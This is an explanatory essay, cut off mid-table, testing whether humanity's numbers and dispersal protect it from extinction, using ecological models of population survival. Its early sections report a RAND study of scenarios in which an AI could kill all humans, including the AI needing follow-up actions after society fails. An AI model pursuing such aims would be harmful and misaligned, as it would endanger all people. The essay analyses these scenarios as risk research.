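# Does a large and widely dispersed population protect humanity from extinction after a catastrophe?

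## The claim that people are too many and too scattered to die out

More than eight billion people live on every continent, and many who write about disasters infer that no single disaster is likely to kill everyone. This inference affects how seriously to take nuclear war, engineered disease and artificial intelligence (AI) as extinction threats. It rests on assumptions about how populations survive or die out, a subject ecologists have long studied in other animals.

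In the 2025 Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, described how a team of three investigated whether AI could cause human extinction. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have.

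The RAND team was trying to refute that hypothesis, so quoting it as RAND's verdict misrepresents the study. One convincing scenario would be enough, and the team looked for one in nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. It asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and left aside whether it would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reproduces a passage in which the team calls one of its own scenarios "a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

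The argument predates the worry about AI. Martin (1982), in *Critique of nuclear extinction*, found little or no scientific basis for the idea that nuclear war could kill most or all of the world's people, though the paper appeared a year before the first widely read studies of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, Jeffrey Ladish estimated that nuclear blasts could destroy at most about 2.17 million square kilometres, compared with 10.2 million of urban land. (The urban figure is 2% of the whole globe, sea included; 2% of the land alone is about 3 million, which is still more than the blasts could cover.) Ladish adds that even a war among NATO, Russia and China would cause no blast damage in Africa or South America.

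Quartz's *Humanity will outlive climate change and nuclear war* gives a cruder calculation. If 10,000 warheads hit the 10,000 most populous urban areas and killed every inhabitant, about 1.6 billion people would die and some 6 billion would be alive the next month. The article likens people to ants because both are "numerous and dispersed". The calculation counts only deaths in the targeted areas, so it leaves out famine.

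Others apply the same reasoning to disease and social breakdown. The palaeontologist Nick Longrich (2020) notes in *Will humans go extinct?* that if a pandemic or a nuclear war killed 99% of the population, millions would remain to rebuild. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) applies similar reasoning to the years after a worldwide collapse, more carefully and with explicit estimates. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus has made the same case, describing people as "genetically diverse, geographically diverse, and remarkably resourceful". In July 2025, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he raised his estimate of the danger from AI to about 3% but kept the point about diversity.

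The argument is popular among forecasters too. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, who called the difficulty of killing nearly everyone "perhaps the most common argument against AI extinction". *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of research on extinction risks, is more guarded. It allows that humans "may be hard to wipe out" but finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war and pandemics are as causes of extinction.

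### The arithmetic and the premises

Much of the claim's appeal comes from arithmetic. If a catastrophe kills a fraction *m* of *N* people, *N* × (1 − *m*) survive. In a population of eight billion, many people would remain even if the death toll were far higher than any in recorded history.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
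| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Vermeer and Rodriguez both discuss a catastrophe that kills 99.99% of people. It would leave about as many people as live in Bhutan, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Each additional nine in the death rate cuts the number of survivors tenfold, so the rate has to reach ten nines, 99.99999999%, before the expected number of survivors falls below one. For comparison, Quartz puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic at less than 3% of the world's population.

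The sums are right. But the percentage goes in as an assumption, and nothing in the formula explains why a catastrophe that kills 99.99% of people would spare the rest. Nor does it cover what happens to the survivors afterwards. An argument that humanity would survive has to supply both, and it needs four premises to do so:

- Premise 1 (numbers): People are so many that no catastrophe would kill them all directly.
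- Premise 2 (dispersal): People live in so many places that some groups would escape any catastrophe.
- Premise 3 (regrowth): The survivors, even if few, would persist and multiply.
- Premise 4 (the harm ends): The cause of death stops acting before everyone is dead.

RAND's "plentiful" and "dispersed" correspond to Premises 1 and 2, and "adaptable" is a large part of the case for Premise 3. Nothing in the slogan corresponds to Premise 4, and most versions of the argument leave it out, probably because it is plainly true in the familiar examples. An asteroid strikes once, warheads run out, and the dust from an eruption settles within years. The word "survivors" also suggests that the danger has passed.

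The conclusion fails without Premise 4, though. If the catastrophe that left 800,000 people alive struck again with the same force, it would leave 80, and a third such catastrophe would leave nobody. In practice, the second would probably kill a smaller share, since the remaining people would be the hardest to reach. So extinction is not guaranteed if Premise 4 fails, but the first three premises cannot rule it out, because a group that escaped once may not escape again, and the population cannot grow while deaths exceed births.

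The more careful writers state the assumption openly. Rodriguez asks only whether collapse would lead more or less directly to extinction, and treats a second catastrophe as a separate question. Vermeer's team considers the attacker's side and argues that an AI trying to cause extinction would have to keep working without people to maintain it, because "follow-up actions" would be necessary after society began to fail. According to the RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable, a surviving population could be large enough to recover and still face a high risk of extinction, because it would be much more vulnerable to later threats.

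### Extinction, collapse and mass death

Much of the disagreement about these premises comes from people using one term for different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people use p(doom), AI researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, in different senses. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who give the same number may disagree about whether anyone would survive.

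Mass death is the death of a very large number of people, whether or not their institutions survive. Collapse is the worldwide failure of government and of food, water and power systems, with some people surviving. Rodriguez counts it as collapse only if nearly all such systems fail at once for more than six months. Mass death does not necessarily cause collapse. Rodriguez considers a catastrophe that kills half the world's people but leaves roads, bridges and power lines intact, and strongly suspects that the four billion survivors would keep critical systems running in at least some regions.

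Collapse also does not amount to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point against loose arguments about AI. A process that devastates the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors, because populations are dispersed and differ in how much they depend on infrastructure. The paper also distinguishes extinction from the loss of the ability to reproduce. If the only people left were too old to have children, the species would still exist, but without some medical remedy it would die out.

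This puts a burden of proof on anyone who predicts extinction, and it is the strongest initial point in the claim's favor. People who make the claim have a burden too, because finding a missing step in one argument for extinction does not show that people would survive. To show that, they need evidence for the four premises.

For some purposes, the difference between a catastrophe that kills almost everyone and one that kills everyone matters most. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, argue that reducing the risk of extinction from bioweapons could be worth a great deal even if the probability is low, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Their calculation therefore depends on whether the last 800,000 people survive, even though their deaths would add little to a toll of billions.

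### How ecologists describe a population

Population density, the number of people per unit of area, can matter separately from population size. Eight billion people on about 149 million square kilometres of land average roughly 54 per square kilometre. If the 800,000 survivors of the 99.99% catastrophe were spread evenly, each would have about 186 square kilometres. Real survivors would clump together, so this average exaggerates their isolation, but whether they could find one another bears directly on Premise 3.

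The world's population growth rate is births minus deaths over a period, as a share of the population. In the long run, whether this rate is positive or negative matters more than the number of people at the start. If 800,000 survivors grew by 1% a year, they would be eight billion again in about 930 years. If they shrank by 1% a year, the last of them would die after about 1,350 years. A population of eight billion shrinking at the same rate would last about 2,270 years, so starting with ten thousand times as many people would delay extinction by a little over nine centuries.

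A population can die out without a disaster if it keeps shrinking. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) extrapolates from the fall in the ratio of young children to adults of childbearing age between 2020 and 2025, and projects human extinction in 2394. Two data points five years apart are very weak support for a forecast of nearly four centuries, and birth rates could rise again. But the calculation is a sound illustration of what happens if a negative growth rate is never reversed.

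Growth rates also vary by chance, and ecologists distinguish two kinds of variation. The first, demographic stochasticity, is chance in individual births and deaths. If a small band's next generation consists of four children, and boys and girls are equally likely, the probability that all four are the same sex is one in eight. With ten children it is one in 512. Chance differences between individuals average out as numbers rise, so demographic stochasticity matters mainly in small populations.

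Environmental stochasticity is year-to-year variation in conditions that raises or lowers survival and births across a whole population at once. A drought that kills a fifth of a village of 100 people may also kill a fifth of a country of 100 million, if the whole country depends on the same rain. A larger population does not average out this variation, because the same conditions affect all its members.

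Ecology is relevant to the claim because it studies how populations vanish. Humans have never gone extinct, so there is no human record from which to estimate the odds. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* notes that researchers have made predictive studies of extinction for a range of plants and animals but none for *Homo sapiens*. Other species provide thousands of cases, including the passenger pigeon, which went from billions of birds to none.

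Mathematical models of populations can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on. *Growth Models Under Uniform Catastrophes* (2026) shows that a single colony struck by repeated catastrophes dies out with probability one, whatever its growth rate, and that dispersal lengthens the population's survival. In *Extinction time in growth models subject to geometric catastrophes* (2021), dispersal may or may not help, because many colonies offer more chances of survival but also suffer more catastrophes between them, and a small colony is easier to wipe out than a large one. Neither paper models human populations, but both suggest that dispersal protects a population only under certain conditions.

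The main reason for caution about all such evidence is that people plan, farm, trade and teach. Longrich gives this the most weight. Whales took millions of years to evolve flippers and sonar, whereas people invented boats and fish-finders within millennia, and telling someone to wash their hands takes a second. Longrich thinks that people given ten years' warning of an asteroid could probably store enough food to survive years of cold and darkness, which no other animal could do. A mechanism that destroyed a bird or a fish may therefore not work on people, and each case must be checked separately to see whether farming, tools or instruction would block it.

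Longrich grants that the trade and travel that let one region send food and vaccines to another also spread viruses and financial crises around the world. Humans are also biologically vulnerable because they are large, warm-blooded, in constant need of food and slow to breed. According to Longrich, slow breeding is why mammoths and ground sloths could not withstand human hunters.

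## What a large population protects against

A large population is harder to destroy than a small one, but how much harder depends on what is killing its members. Lande (1993), *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, is still a usual starting point. The biologist Russell Lande modeled a population that grows at a constant average rate until it reaches *K*, the largest number its environment can support, and treated it as extinct when one individual remained. He calculated how the average time to extinction rises with *K* for each source of bad luck separately. The results depend on the source, but even more on whether the population still grows in the long run after accounting for the bad luck.

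### Populations that can grow back

Demographic stochasticity is the easiest danger for a population to outgrow. If it is the only danger and long-run growth is positive, the time to extinction rises almost exponentially with the population ceiling, *K*. (It is roughly proportional to *e*^(*aK*)/*K*, where *a* is twice the average growth rate divided by the variance in individuals' reproductive success.) This is because the population disappears only if many individuals are unlucky at about the same time, and a larger population has more individuals who would have to be unlucky. With growth of 1% a year and a variance of 1, the value in Lande's graphs, a population lasts about 240,000 years on average if its ceiling is 500 and about 2.5 billion years if its ceiling is 1,000.

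A large population protects less against environmental stochasticity, because a bad year affects everyone. The time to extinction rises as a power of *K*, and the exponent is twice the average growth rate divided by its year-to-year variance, minus one. If growth averages 1% a year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the exponent is 1, and a population ten times as large lasts ten times as long. If the standard deviation is 12 points, the larger population lasts only about two and a half times as long. Above roughly 14 points, the long-run growth rate is negative even though the average is still 1%, because a population that loses half its members has to double to recover.

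Lande modelled catastrophes that strike at random times and kill the same share of the population each time. Here too, the time to extinction follows a power law in *K*, provided the population can usually recover between catastrophes. In Lande's example, each catastrophe kills 86.5% of the population. A population growing at 1% a year needs 200 years to make up that loss, so its long-run growth is positive only if such catastrophes come less often than once every 200 years on average. If they come less often than about once every 640 years, the time to extinction rises more than proportionally with *K*.

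The power law arises because each bad year or catastrophe removes a share of whoever is left. A population ten times as large can therefore survive only a slightly longer run of them. If each catastrophe kills 90%, the larger population can survive exactly one more. Each additional bad year or catastrophe makes a run less likely by a roughly constant factor, so every tenfold increase in *K* multiplies the time to extinction by about the same amount.

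These results support Premise 1, and Lande meant them to correct the excessive pessimism of earlier ecologists, who had concluded that large numbers give little protection against environmental variation and even less against catastrophes. Lande traced this conclusion to models in which the population's long-run growth was negative, and remarked that few species would exist today if this were generally true.

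However, Lande's method is reliable only for slow-growing populations, because it extrapolates from ordinary fluctuations to the very large ones that cause extinction, as Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010) point out in *Stochastic models of population extinction*. Lande also assumed that each year's conditions are independent of the previous year's. If bad conditions persist for long enough, according to Ovaskainen and Meerson, the risk of extinction no longer depends on *K*. *Impact of environmental colored noise in single-species population dynamics* (2017) derives a power law for populations that grow on average, but with an exponent that shrinks as the noise becomes stronger and more persistent.

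### Populations that keep shrinking

When long-run growth is negative, the time to extinction rises only with the logarithm of the population, whichever kind of chance is involved. Suppose a population of 8.2 billion shrinks by 10% every year. After *t* years, 8.2 billion × 0.9^*t* people remain. One person remains when *t* is ln(8,200,000,000) divided by −ln(0.9), which is 22.83 / 0.105, or about 217 years.

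If the population halves every 6.6 years, doubling its starting size delays extinction by only 6.6 years. A population of 8.2 billion would fall to a single person after about 33 halvings.

The calculation assumes a constant rate of loss. If the cause of death weakens as people become scarce, the decline may stop well short of zero, a possibility discussed under Premise 4. But while the decline lasts, chance has little effect on the outcome. The US National Academies similarly say that once conditions prevent a wildlife population from sustaining positive growth, nobody needs a sophisticated risk analysis to know that it will die out unless people intervene.

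Real populations that died out fit the logarithmic pattern. In *Scaling the extinction vortex*, Williams, McRae and colleagues (2021) compiled counts of 35 vertebrate populations, mostly birds, that had been monitored for 10 to 48 years until they disappeared. The logarithm of abundance predicted the number of years remaining much better than abundance did. The declines also became steeper towards the end, so assuming a constant rate may overestimate how long the last survivors have left. However, every population in the sample died out, so the study cannot show how often large populations avoid extinction.

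The persistent causes of modern extinctions are usually human. Lande (1998), in *Anthropogenic, Ecological and Genetic Factors in Extinction and Conservation*, lists land development, overexploitation, pollution and the introduction of species to new places as the primary causes of decline. All of these can last for generations, and none is due to chance.

### Three kinds of shock

A single catastrophe can kill a fixed number of people, a fixed share of the population, or everyone exposed to it. The table compares what happens to a small and a large population in each case.

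| Shock | Survivors out of 8.2 million | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Kills 5 million people | 3.2 million | 8.195 billion |
| Kills 99.99% of people | 820 | 820,000 |
| Kills everyone exposed, and everyone is exposed | 0 | 0 |

A large population protects best against causes that can kill only a limited number of people. Nuclear blast comes close to this, since the number of warheads is limited. A large population helps less in the famine that might follow. If the remaining harvests can feed only 100 million people, then about 100 million can live on them, whether the population beforehand was two billion or eight billion.

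When a catastrophe kills a fixed share of people, a larger population leaves proportionally more survivors, but the chance that nobody survives depends on whether people's fates are independent. If each of 8.2 billion people separately has one chance in 10,000 of living, the odds against everyone dying are a number with more than 350,000 digits. If instead there is a 1% chance that a new pathogen reaches and kills everybody, the chance of extinction is 1%, and it would be the same with 8,000 people. The first calculation assumes that deaths are independent, while people worried about extinction mostly have a common cause in mind.

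The assumption that a catastrophe kills a fixed share of the population is also a modelling convenience. Wilcox and Elderd (2003) note that widespread advice to protect species by increasing their numbers rests on simple models of catastrophes, which often treat them as random events that remove a large portion of the population. Such a model cannot produce a catastrophe that kills every member of a large population at once. Williams and colleagues mention avalanches, floods and forest fires as events that can directly eradicate a whole animal population. Those are local populations, and nothing comparable has happened to people worldwide. Surviving a shock of this kind depends on how many people are outside its reach, and the total population is only a rough guide to that number.

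### Do abundant populations die out less often?

The evidence that larger numbers protect against extinction is strong for small populations. In 1988 Pimm, Jones and Diamond examined 355 populations of British land birds, from 100 species on 16 islands, and found that the risk of extinction fell sharply as average population size rose. The risk was also higher for species whose numbers fluctuated more, as the theory predicts.

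*Times to extinction for small populations of large birds* (1993) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, using counts of crows, owls and hawks on 14 European islands over 29 to 66 consecutive years. Populations that never exceeded one or two breeding pairs had a median lifetime of one to five years. Each additional pair, up to three, multiplied the lifetime by three or four, and further pairs increased it more slowly. This is roughly what one would expect if chance events in individual births and deaths are the main threat to the smallest populations, with events that harm the whole population at once becoming the main threat as numbers grow.

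Plants show a similar pattern. *Population extinctions driven by climate change, population size, and time since observation* (Kaye, Bahm and colleagues, 2019) reports repeat surveys, up to 29 years apart, of 205 populations of a rare orchid in California and Oregon. Botanists could no longer find 34% of the populations. In the fitted model, the odds of disappearing were about one-fifth as high for a population ten times as large, and the estimated probability was close to zero for populations of more than 100 plants. Some of the missing populations may have survived, because orchids can lie dormant underground for years and a small dormant population is easy to miss.

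Estimates of how large a population must be to avoid extinction can depend heavily on the data, as a long dispute over bighorn sheep shows. In 1990 Joel Berger argued from 122 populations that herds of 50 or fewer disappear within 50 years, while herds of more than 100 almost never do. *Rapid extinction of mountain sheep populations revisited* tested this against the complete Californian records and found that at least 61% of herds in every size class had lasted 50 years.

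Singer, Zeigenfuss and Spicer (2001), in *Role of patch size, disease, and movement in rapid extinction*, followed 24 herds of sheep that people had moved to new sites. They concluded that persistence correlated mainly with the amount of habitat, and so with the number of sheep it could support, rather than with the number in the herd. Herds of 250 or more were more likely to recover quickly from an epidemic, but there was stronger statistical evidence that the share of the herd that died affected recovery.

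This agrees with Lande's theory, in which a growing population's expected lifetime depends mostly on its carrying capacity, *K*, and very little on its starting size, provided it starts with enough individuals to survive early accidents. Present-day farming and trade support eight billion people. If a catastrophe destroyed much of that system, *K* would fall along with the population, and humanity would have only the protection that the smaller *K* provides.

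These field studies all concern populations far smaller than humanity's, so they cannot show whether going from a million to a billion helps much. *What are the best correlates of predicted extinction risk?* (O'Grady, Reed and colleagues, 2004) comes closer to that question by comparing how well 16 factors predicted extinction in populations of different sizes, across 45 kinds of vertebrate. Population size and trend were clearly the best predictors, though trend was important only in large populations. The extinction times came from computer models, so the agreement with Lande is partly agreement between related models.

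Abundance does not prevent decline either. Daskalova, Myers-Smith and Godlee (2020), in *Rare and common vertebrates span a wide spectrum of population trends*, analysed 9,286 populations of 2,084 species and found that rare species were no more prone to decline than common ones, although small populations fluctuated more. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread declines of formerly common species reshape local assemblages over time*, examined 4,748 sites. At sea, the species that were most abundant at the start declined about three times as steeply as the rarest species then present, and on land about twice as steeply. The rare species still had higher rates of local extinction. Being common seems to give a species more individuals to lose before it goes extinct, but does little to prevent those losses.

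*Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record* (Trubovitz, Renaudie and colleagues, 2023), however, found that abundant species of radiolarians, which are single-celled marine plankton, were no less likely to go extinct than rare ones. Even the rare species probably had far larger populations than any herd of sheep, so the finding may mean only that additional numbers stop helping once a population is very large.

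### Why abundant species can count as threatened

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), the main global register of threatened species, uses five criteria and lists each species in the highest risk category that any one of them supports. One criterion is the rate of decline, so a species whose population falls by 30% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, can be listed as Vulnerable however many individuals remain.

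The long-tailed duck, for example, numbers up to 3.7 million, according to *Demographic History and Inbreeding in Two Declining Sea Duck Species* (Cádiz, Tengstedt and colleagues, 2024). The IUCN still lists it as Vulnerable because the birds that winter in the Baltic declined by an estimated 59% over three generations, while numbers elsewhere were stable. Cádiz and colleagues think a decline in an abundant species can justify concern before it reaches a critical level, and cite the passenger pigeon, which people wiped out within a few decades.

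A large population gives limited protection against a steady proportional decline, because the time to extinction grows only with the logarithm of the starting number. If all 3.7 million ducks declined steadily at the Baltic rate, the last would die after about 51 generations, and starting with twice as many would add only two or three. An agency that waited until the population looked small would have used up most of the time available.

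But a steep decline need not continue. When the Red List classed the Atlantic cod as Vulnerable in 1996, fisheries scientists objected that fishing can greatly reduce a stock without bringing it close to extinction. Managers often reduce a stock on purpose and then try to hold it steady. A local trend can also be a poor guide to the whole species. Red deer are in no danger globally, but Daskalova and colleagues mention a Canadian population that fell from 606 to 194 in seven years.

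*Linking species local trends from assemblage monitoring to global extinction risk*, a 2026 analysis of more than 60,000 populations, found that species in higher-risk categories were more often in local decline. Some of that association is built in, since decline is itself a reason for listing. The decline criterion is easier to justify as a policy for acting early than as an estimate of extinction probability, because the IUCN cannot know which declines will stop, and for an abundant species the trend is more informative than the head count.

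### What is left of Premise 1

A large population protects humanity against many catastrophes. Random swings in births and deaths are very unlikely to wipe out eight billion people, and a weapon or disaster that killed a billion would leave most of humanity alive. If each person's chance of survival is largely independent of everyone else's, some people would almost certainly live through a catastrophe far deadlier than any in history.

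A large population alone does not protect humanity from every catastrophe, because numbers do not help against a single cause that reaches everyone and is lethal to everyone. Ruling out such a cause requires showing that some people would be beyond its reach, which depends on where people live and what connects them.

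## Why scattered groups protect only if their fates are independent

Premise 2 relies on the number of settlements. Any one settlement may well fail after a worldwide collapse, but if there are hundreds, only one has to last. Rodriguez calculates the risk for a catastrophe that leaves eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. Suppose each group has a 99% chance of dying out and the groups' fates are independent, meaning that if one fails, another is no more likely to fail. The probability that all 800 die out is then 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000.

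The result depends heavily on the number of groups. If the same eight million people live in 80 groups of 100,000, the risk is 45%, and if they live in eight groups of a million, it is 92%. Rodriguez is not worried by those two figures, because a large group should be much safer than a small one, and she finds a 99% chance of losing practically everyone in a group of a million implausible. Even for a group of 10,000, she would put that chance no higher than 90%. At that rate, the chance of all 80 groups dying out is only about 1 in 5,000.

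A commenter on Rodriguez's post asked whether some group size gives the best odds, since larger groups are hardier but there are fewer of them. On her numbers, each of ten separate groups has a 99% chance of dying out, and merging them helps only if the merged group's chance is below 0.99^10, or about 90%. Drake and Griffen (2013), in *Experimental demonstration of accelerated extinction in source-sink metapopulations*, similarly found that laboratory populations of water fleas lasted longest when their habitat was divided, but not very finely. Most theoretical models do not predict this, so it is uncertain how general the result is.

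### Reasons to expect separate fates

The calculation holds only if the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez gives several reasons to expect this after a collapse. Almost no catastrophe would damage the whole world equally, so groups would start in different conditions. They would have an incentive to spread out, because supplies would be scattered and neighbours would compete for them. With little transport or communication, a contaminated water source or a disease outbreak in one place would seldom affect people far away. Groups would also differ in their members. Some would be mostly farmers and others mostly lawyers, some would cooperate better than others, and some might happen to include many people with genetic immunity to a particular disease.

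History gives this some support. Natural disasters killed over 3.5 million people in 1931, their deadliest year in the past century, or just under 0.2% of the world's population. Earlier droughts and epidemics sometimes destroyed local societies but usually did not reach people elsewhere.

Rodriguez also warns that the more correlated the groups' fates are, the more her calculation underestimates the risk. A nuclear winter would affect every group, though unevenly, and a severe natural disaster could strike all the groups in a region. Survivors everywhere might be shocked and distrustful, which would make cooperation harder. If only a small part of the world remained habitable, such as a region of Australia, a single disaster could threaten everyone.

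She is most confident that surviving groups' fates would be independent in her worst case, where 99.99% of people die, because the survivors would be few and isolated. But a catastrophe that deadly must already have reached almost every inhabited place. If its cause is still active, the survivors share that danger however far apart they live. Her confidence is therefore easier to justify for later droughts and local epidemics than for the original catastrophe.

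### A cause that reaches every group

Correlated risk is easy to add to the calculation. Let *c* be the probability that one shared cause kills every group. If that does not happen, each of *n* groups still has its own probability *p* of dying out. The total probability of extinction is:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*n*

Adding groups shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. If *c* is 5%, the risk with 800 groups is 5.03%, and even a million groups could not bring it below 5%. The risk has risen from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 20, although each group's chance of surviving its own local troubles is the same as before.

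Uncertainty about *p* has a similar effect. Suppose Rodriguez's 99% is probably right, but there is a one in ten chance that life after the collapse is harder than expected and the true figure is 99.99%. In that case, 800 groups would all die out with probability 0.9999^800, or 92%. Weighting the two possibilities gives an overall risk of about 9%. A group's average chance of dying out has barely moved, from 99% to 99.1%, and if every group independently faced 99.1%, the risk would be only about 1 in 1,400. Nearly all of the increase arises because an error in the estimate would affect every group at once.

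| Number of groups | Independent fates, *p* = 99% | With a 5% shared cause | With a 10% chance that *p* is 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| 80 | 45% | 48% | 50% |
| 800 | 0.03% | 5% | 9% |
| 80,000 | practically 0 | 5% | 0.003% |

The bottom row shows that enough groups can overcome uncertainty about *p*, so long as each has some chance of surviving. But if the one in ten possibility were that no group could survive, the risk would never fall below 10%. Group size also matters, because dividing eight million people into 80,000 groups would leave only 100 in each, which may be too few to last.

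The groups' fates can also be partly correlated. If the 800 groups lie in eight regions, and one drought or epidemic decides the fate of a whole region, humanity has eight chances instead of 800. If each region has a 99% chance of being lost, the risk of extinction is back at 92%. We can therefore tell little about humanity's safety from a map of scattered settlements without some idea of how far the likely disasters extend.

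None of these calculations determines how large *c* is. Rodriguez's point that the damage would be uneven is a reason to think *c* is small, but a cause with uneven effects can still kill everyone if its effects in the least affected place are more than people can survive.

### How groups can replace one another

Rodriguez's calculation treats the loss of a group as permanent, but in nature an empty place often fills up again. Ecologists call a set of separate local populations with some migration between them a metapopulation. When one local population dies out, migrants from the others can resettle its patch, so the metapopulation can last much longer than any single local population.

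In the classical model, developed by the ecologist Richard Levins around 1970, each occupied patch empties at a rate *e* and would found new populations at a rate *m* if all the other patches were vacant. The share of patches occupied settles at 1 − *e*/*m*. If a settlement has a 2% chance of failing each year and could found a new one every 25 years, half the habitable places are occupied in the long run. If it could found one only every 50 years, the share falls to zero. The model assumes that patches empty at different times, so there are always occupied patches to supply colonists.

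Migrants can also keep a local population from dying out, which ecologists call the rescue effect. *Immigration allows population persistence and maintains genetic diversity* describes an example among butterflies in 17 groups of alpine meadows in Alberta. From 2001 to 2008, researchers removed every adult they saw in two adjacent meadows, trying to cause a local extinction. The removals cut reproduction there by more than 75%, but neither population died out, because butterflies kept arriving from elsewhere. Extinction did not become more likely in the surrounding meadows either.

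In theory, contact between populations can save them when each would die out alone. According to *Stochastic population growth in spatially heterogeneous environments*, this can happen when conditions in different patches are only weakly correlated. Suppose the insects in an isolated meadow double in a good year and fall to 40% of their number in a bad one, and that good and bad years are equally common. A good year and a bad year together leave 80% of the insects, so the population eventually dies out.

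The insects could instead spread evenly between two such meadows every year. If the meadows have independent weather, both have a good year a quarter of the time and both have a bad year a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, the population doubles in one meadow and falls to 40% in the other, so the total grows by 20%. Four typical years multiply the population by 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.4, or 1.15, which is almost 4% growth a year. If the two meadows always have the same weather, the insects die out as fast as they would in one.

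In most experiments, contact between populations helps them persist, but the results vary. In *Extinction Dynamics in Experimental Metapopulations*, connected populations of a small annual plant outlasted isolated ones, though persistence did not rise in proportion to migration. *Environment, but not migration rate, influences extinction risk in experimental metapopulations* reports that the amount of migration did not affect extinction risk in water fleas.

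An experiment on springtails, tiny soil animals that need moisture, comes closer to the situation of people after a worldwide disaster. Li, Memmott and Clements (2023), in *Corridor quality buffers extinction under extreme droughts in experimental metapopulations*, built 60 miniature landscapes, each with four patches joined by four corridors. In 48 of them they gradually dried out all the patches, quickly or slowly, and kept the corridors moist in half of those 48. Moist corridors lengthened survival by about 16% in the fitted model, or roughly two weeks. The springtails still died out in all 48 landscapes within about 16 weeks, while populations in the 12 that received constant water remained stable. The researchers mistakenly did not assign treatments at random, so the size of the effect is less certain than the extinctions. Moving between patches helped while some were wetter than others,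 but eventually all of them became too dry to survive in.

### When contact makes groups fail together

Movement between groups can also make their numbers rise and fall together, which ecologists call synchrony. According to a team led by Luo (2021), this movement steadies each local population, which lowers the risk of local extinction, but it also increases synchrony, which raises the risk that the whole metapopulation disappears.

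Fox and colleagues (2017), in *Population extinctions can increase metapopulation persistence*, showed the danger of synchronized populations in an experiment with single-celled predators and their prey, living in separate patches. The predators multiply, eat most of the prey and then starve, so the numbers of both rise and fall in cycles. When many individuals moved between patches, the cycles fell into step and every population crashed at once, leaving no source of colonists. When the researchers deliberately wiped out single populations, the remaining patches stayed out of step and the metapopulation (all the patches together) lasted longer.

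*The three regimes of spatial recovery* explains that this remedy fails when movement is very strong, because synchrony returns almost instantly and local extinctions frequent enough to prevent it would themselves destroy the metapopulation. When movement is weak, the patches are unlikely to synchronise in the first place. The experiment also depended on populations that were already cycling, because movement synchronises populations mainly by aligning existing cycles. Human numbers do not cycle like this, so the result is a reason to worry about simultaneous crashes in general but only weak evidence that migration would cause them among people.

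Shared weather is a more relevant source of synchrony than movement between populations, and probably a worse one. *Metapopulation dynamics in a changing climate* studied the Glanville fritillary, a butterfly of the Åland islands in Finland, where local populations constantly disappear and reappear. It argues that when movement causes the synchrony, there are at least migrants who can resettle empty patches. When shared weather causes it, the neighbouring populations are declining too and can supply few migrants.

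Droughts have been making the Åland populations fluctuate more widely and more in step, but the butterfly survived 2018, the driest growing season since at least 1959. Van Dis, Jones and colleagues, in *Butterfly abundances but not patch occupancy buffered by vegetation heterogeneity*, analysed 24 years of surveys covering more than 4,000 patches to find out what might have protected it. In dry years, butterflies tended to be more numerous in patches with lusher vegetation, and in wet years in patches with more varied vegetation. This suggests that living in different conditions protects scattered populations, and that distance alone may protect them little. The evidence is correlational, though, and varied conditions are not always enough. Van Dis and colleagues mention that a metapopulation of another butterfly, Edith's checkerspot, died out in central California after large environmental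 disturbances.

More movement is also not necessarily better on a real landscape. Tao, Hastings and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape fragmentation overturns classical metapopulation thinking*, simulated individuals on irregular maps of habitat instead of the neat patches of earlier models. On badly fragmented landscapes, species that stayed near home often outlasted those that travelled far, because many of the travellers landed where they could not live. Fragmentation also tended to increase synchrony among the travellers and reduce it among those that stayed. People would probably lose less by travelling, because they can send scouts and turn back, while the simulated animals land at random.

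The most obvious danger of contact between human groups is infection, which, as Longrich noted, travels by the same routes as help. The shared-cause formula gives a rough idea of when contact is worth the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that regular contact lowers each group's chance of dying out from 99% to 95% but raises the chance of an epidemic that kills everyone from 1% to 5%. With eight groups, contact reduces the risk of extinction from 92% to 68%, and with 80 groups from 45% to about 7%. With 800 groups, it raises the risk from 1% to 5%, because, barring such an epidemic, at least one isolated group would almost certainly survive without help. Scattered survivors would have most to gain from contact when few groups remain, provided the infection that killed the others is no longer circulating.

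### The links between people today

Human groups are far more closely connected now than Rodriguez expects them to be after a collapse. Some of these links make everyday life safer but a general failure more likely. Hospitals, power companies and fire services, for example, save money by keeping smaller reserves and borrowing from their neighbours when demand is high. This fails when all the neighbours need help at once. Rodriguez cites an experiment in which volunteers ran imaginary power companies serving ten cities. Companies that could shift power between cities were 35 times as likely to suffer a failure in all ten.

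| Link | How it ties groups together now | What a collapse would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and specialised production | A failure in one region stops supplies of food, fuel or parts in others | Cut most of it |
| Pooled reserves | Neighbours who rely on each other's spare capacity run short together | Cut most of it |
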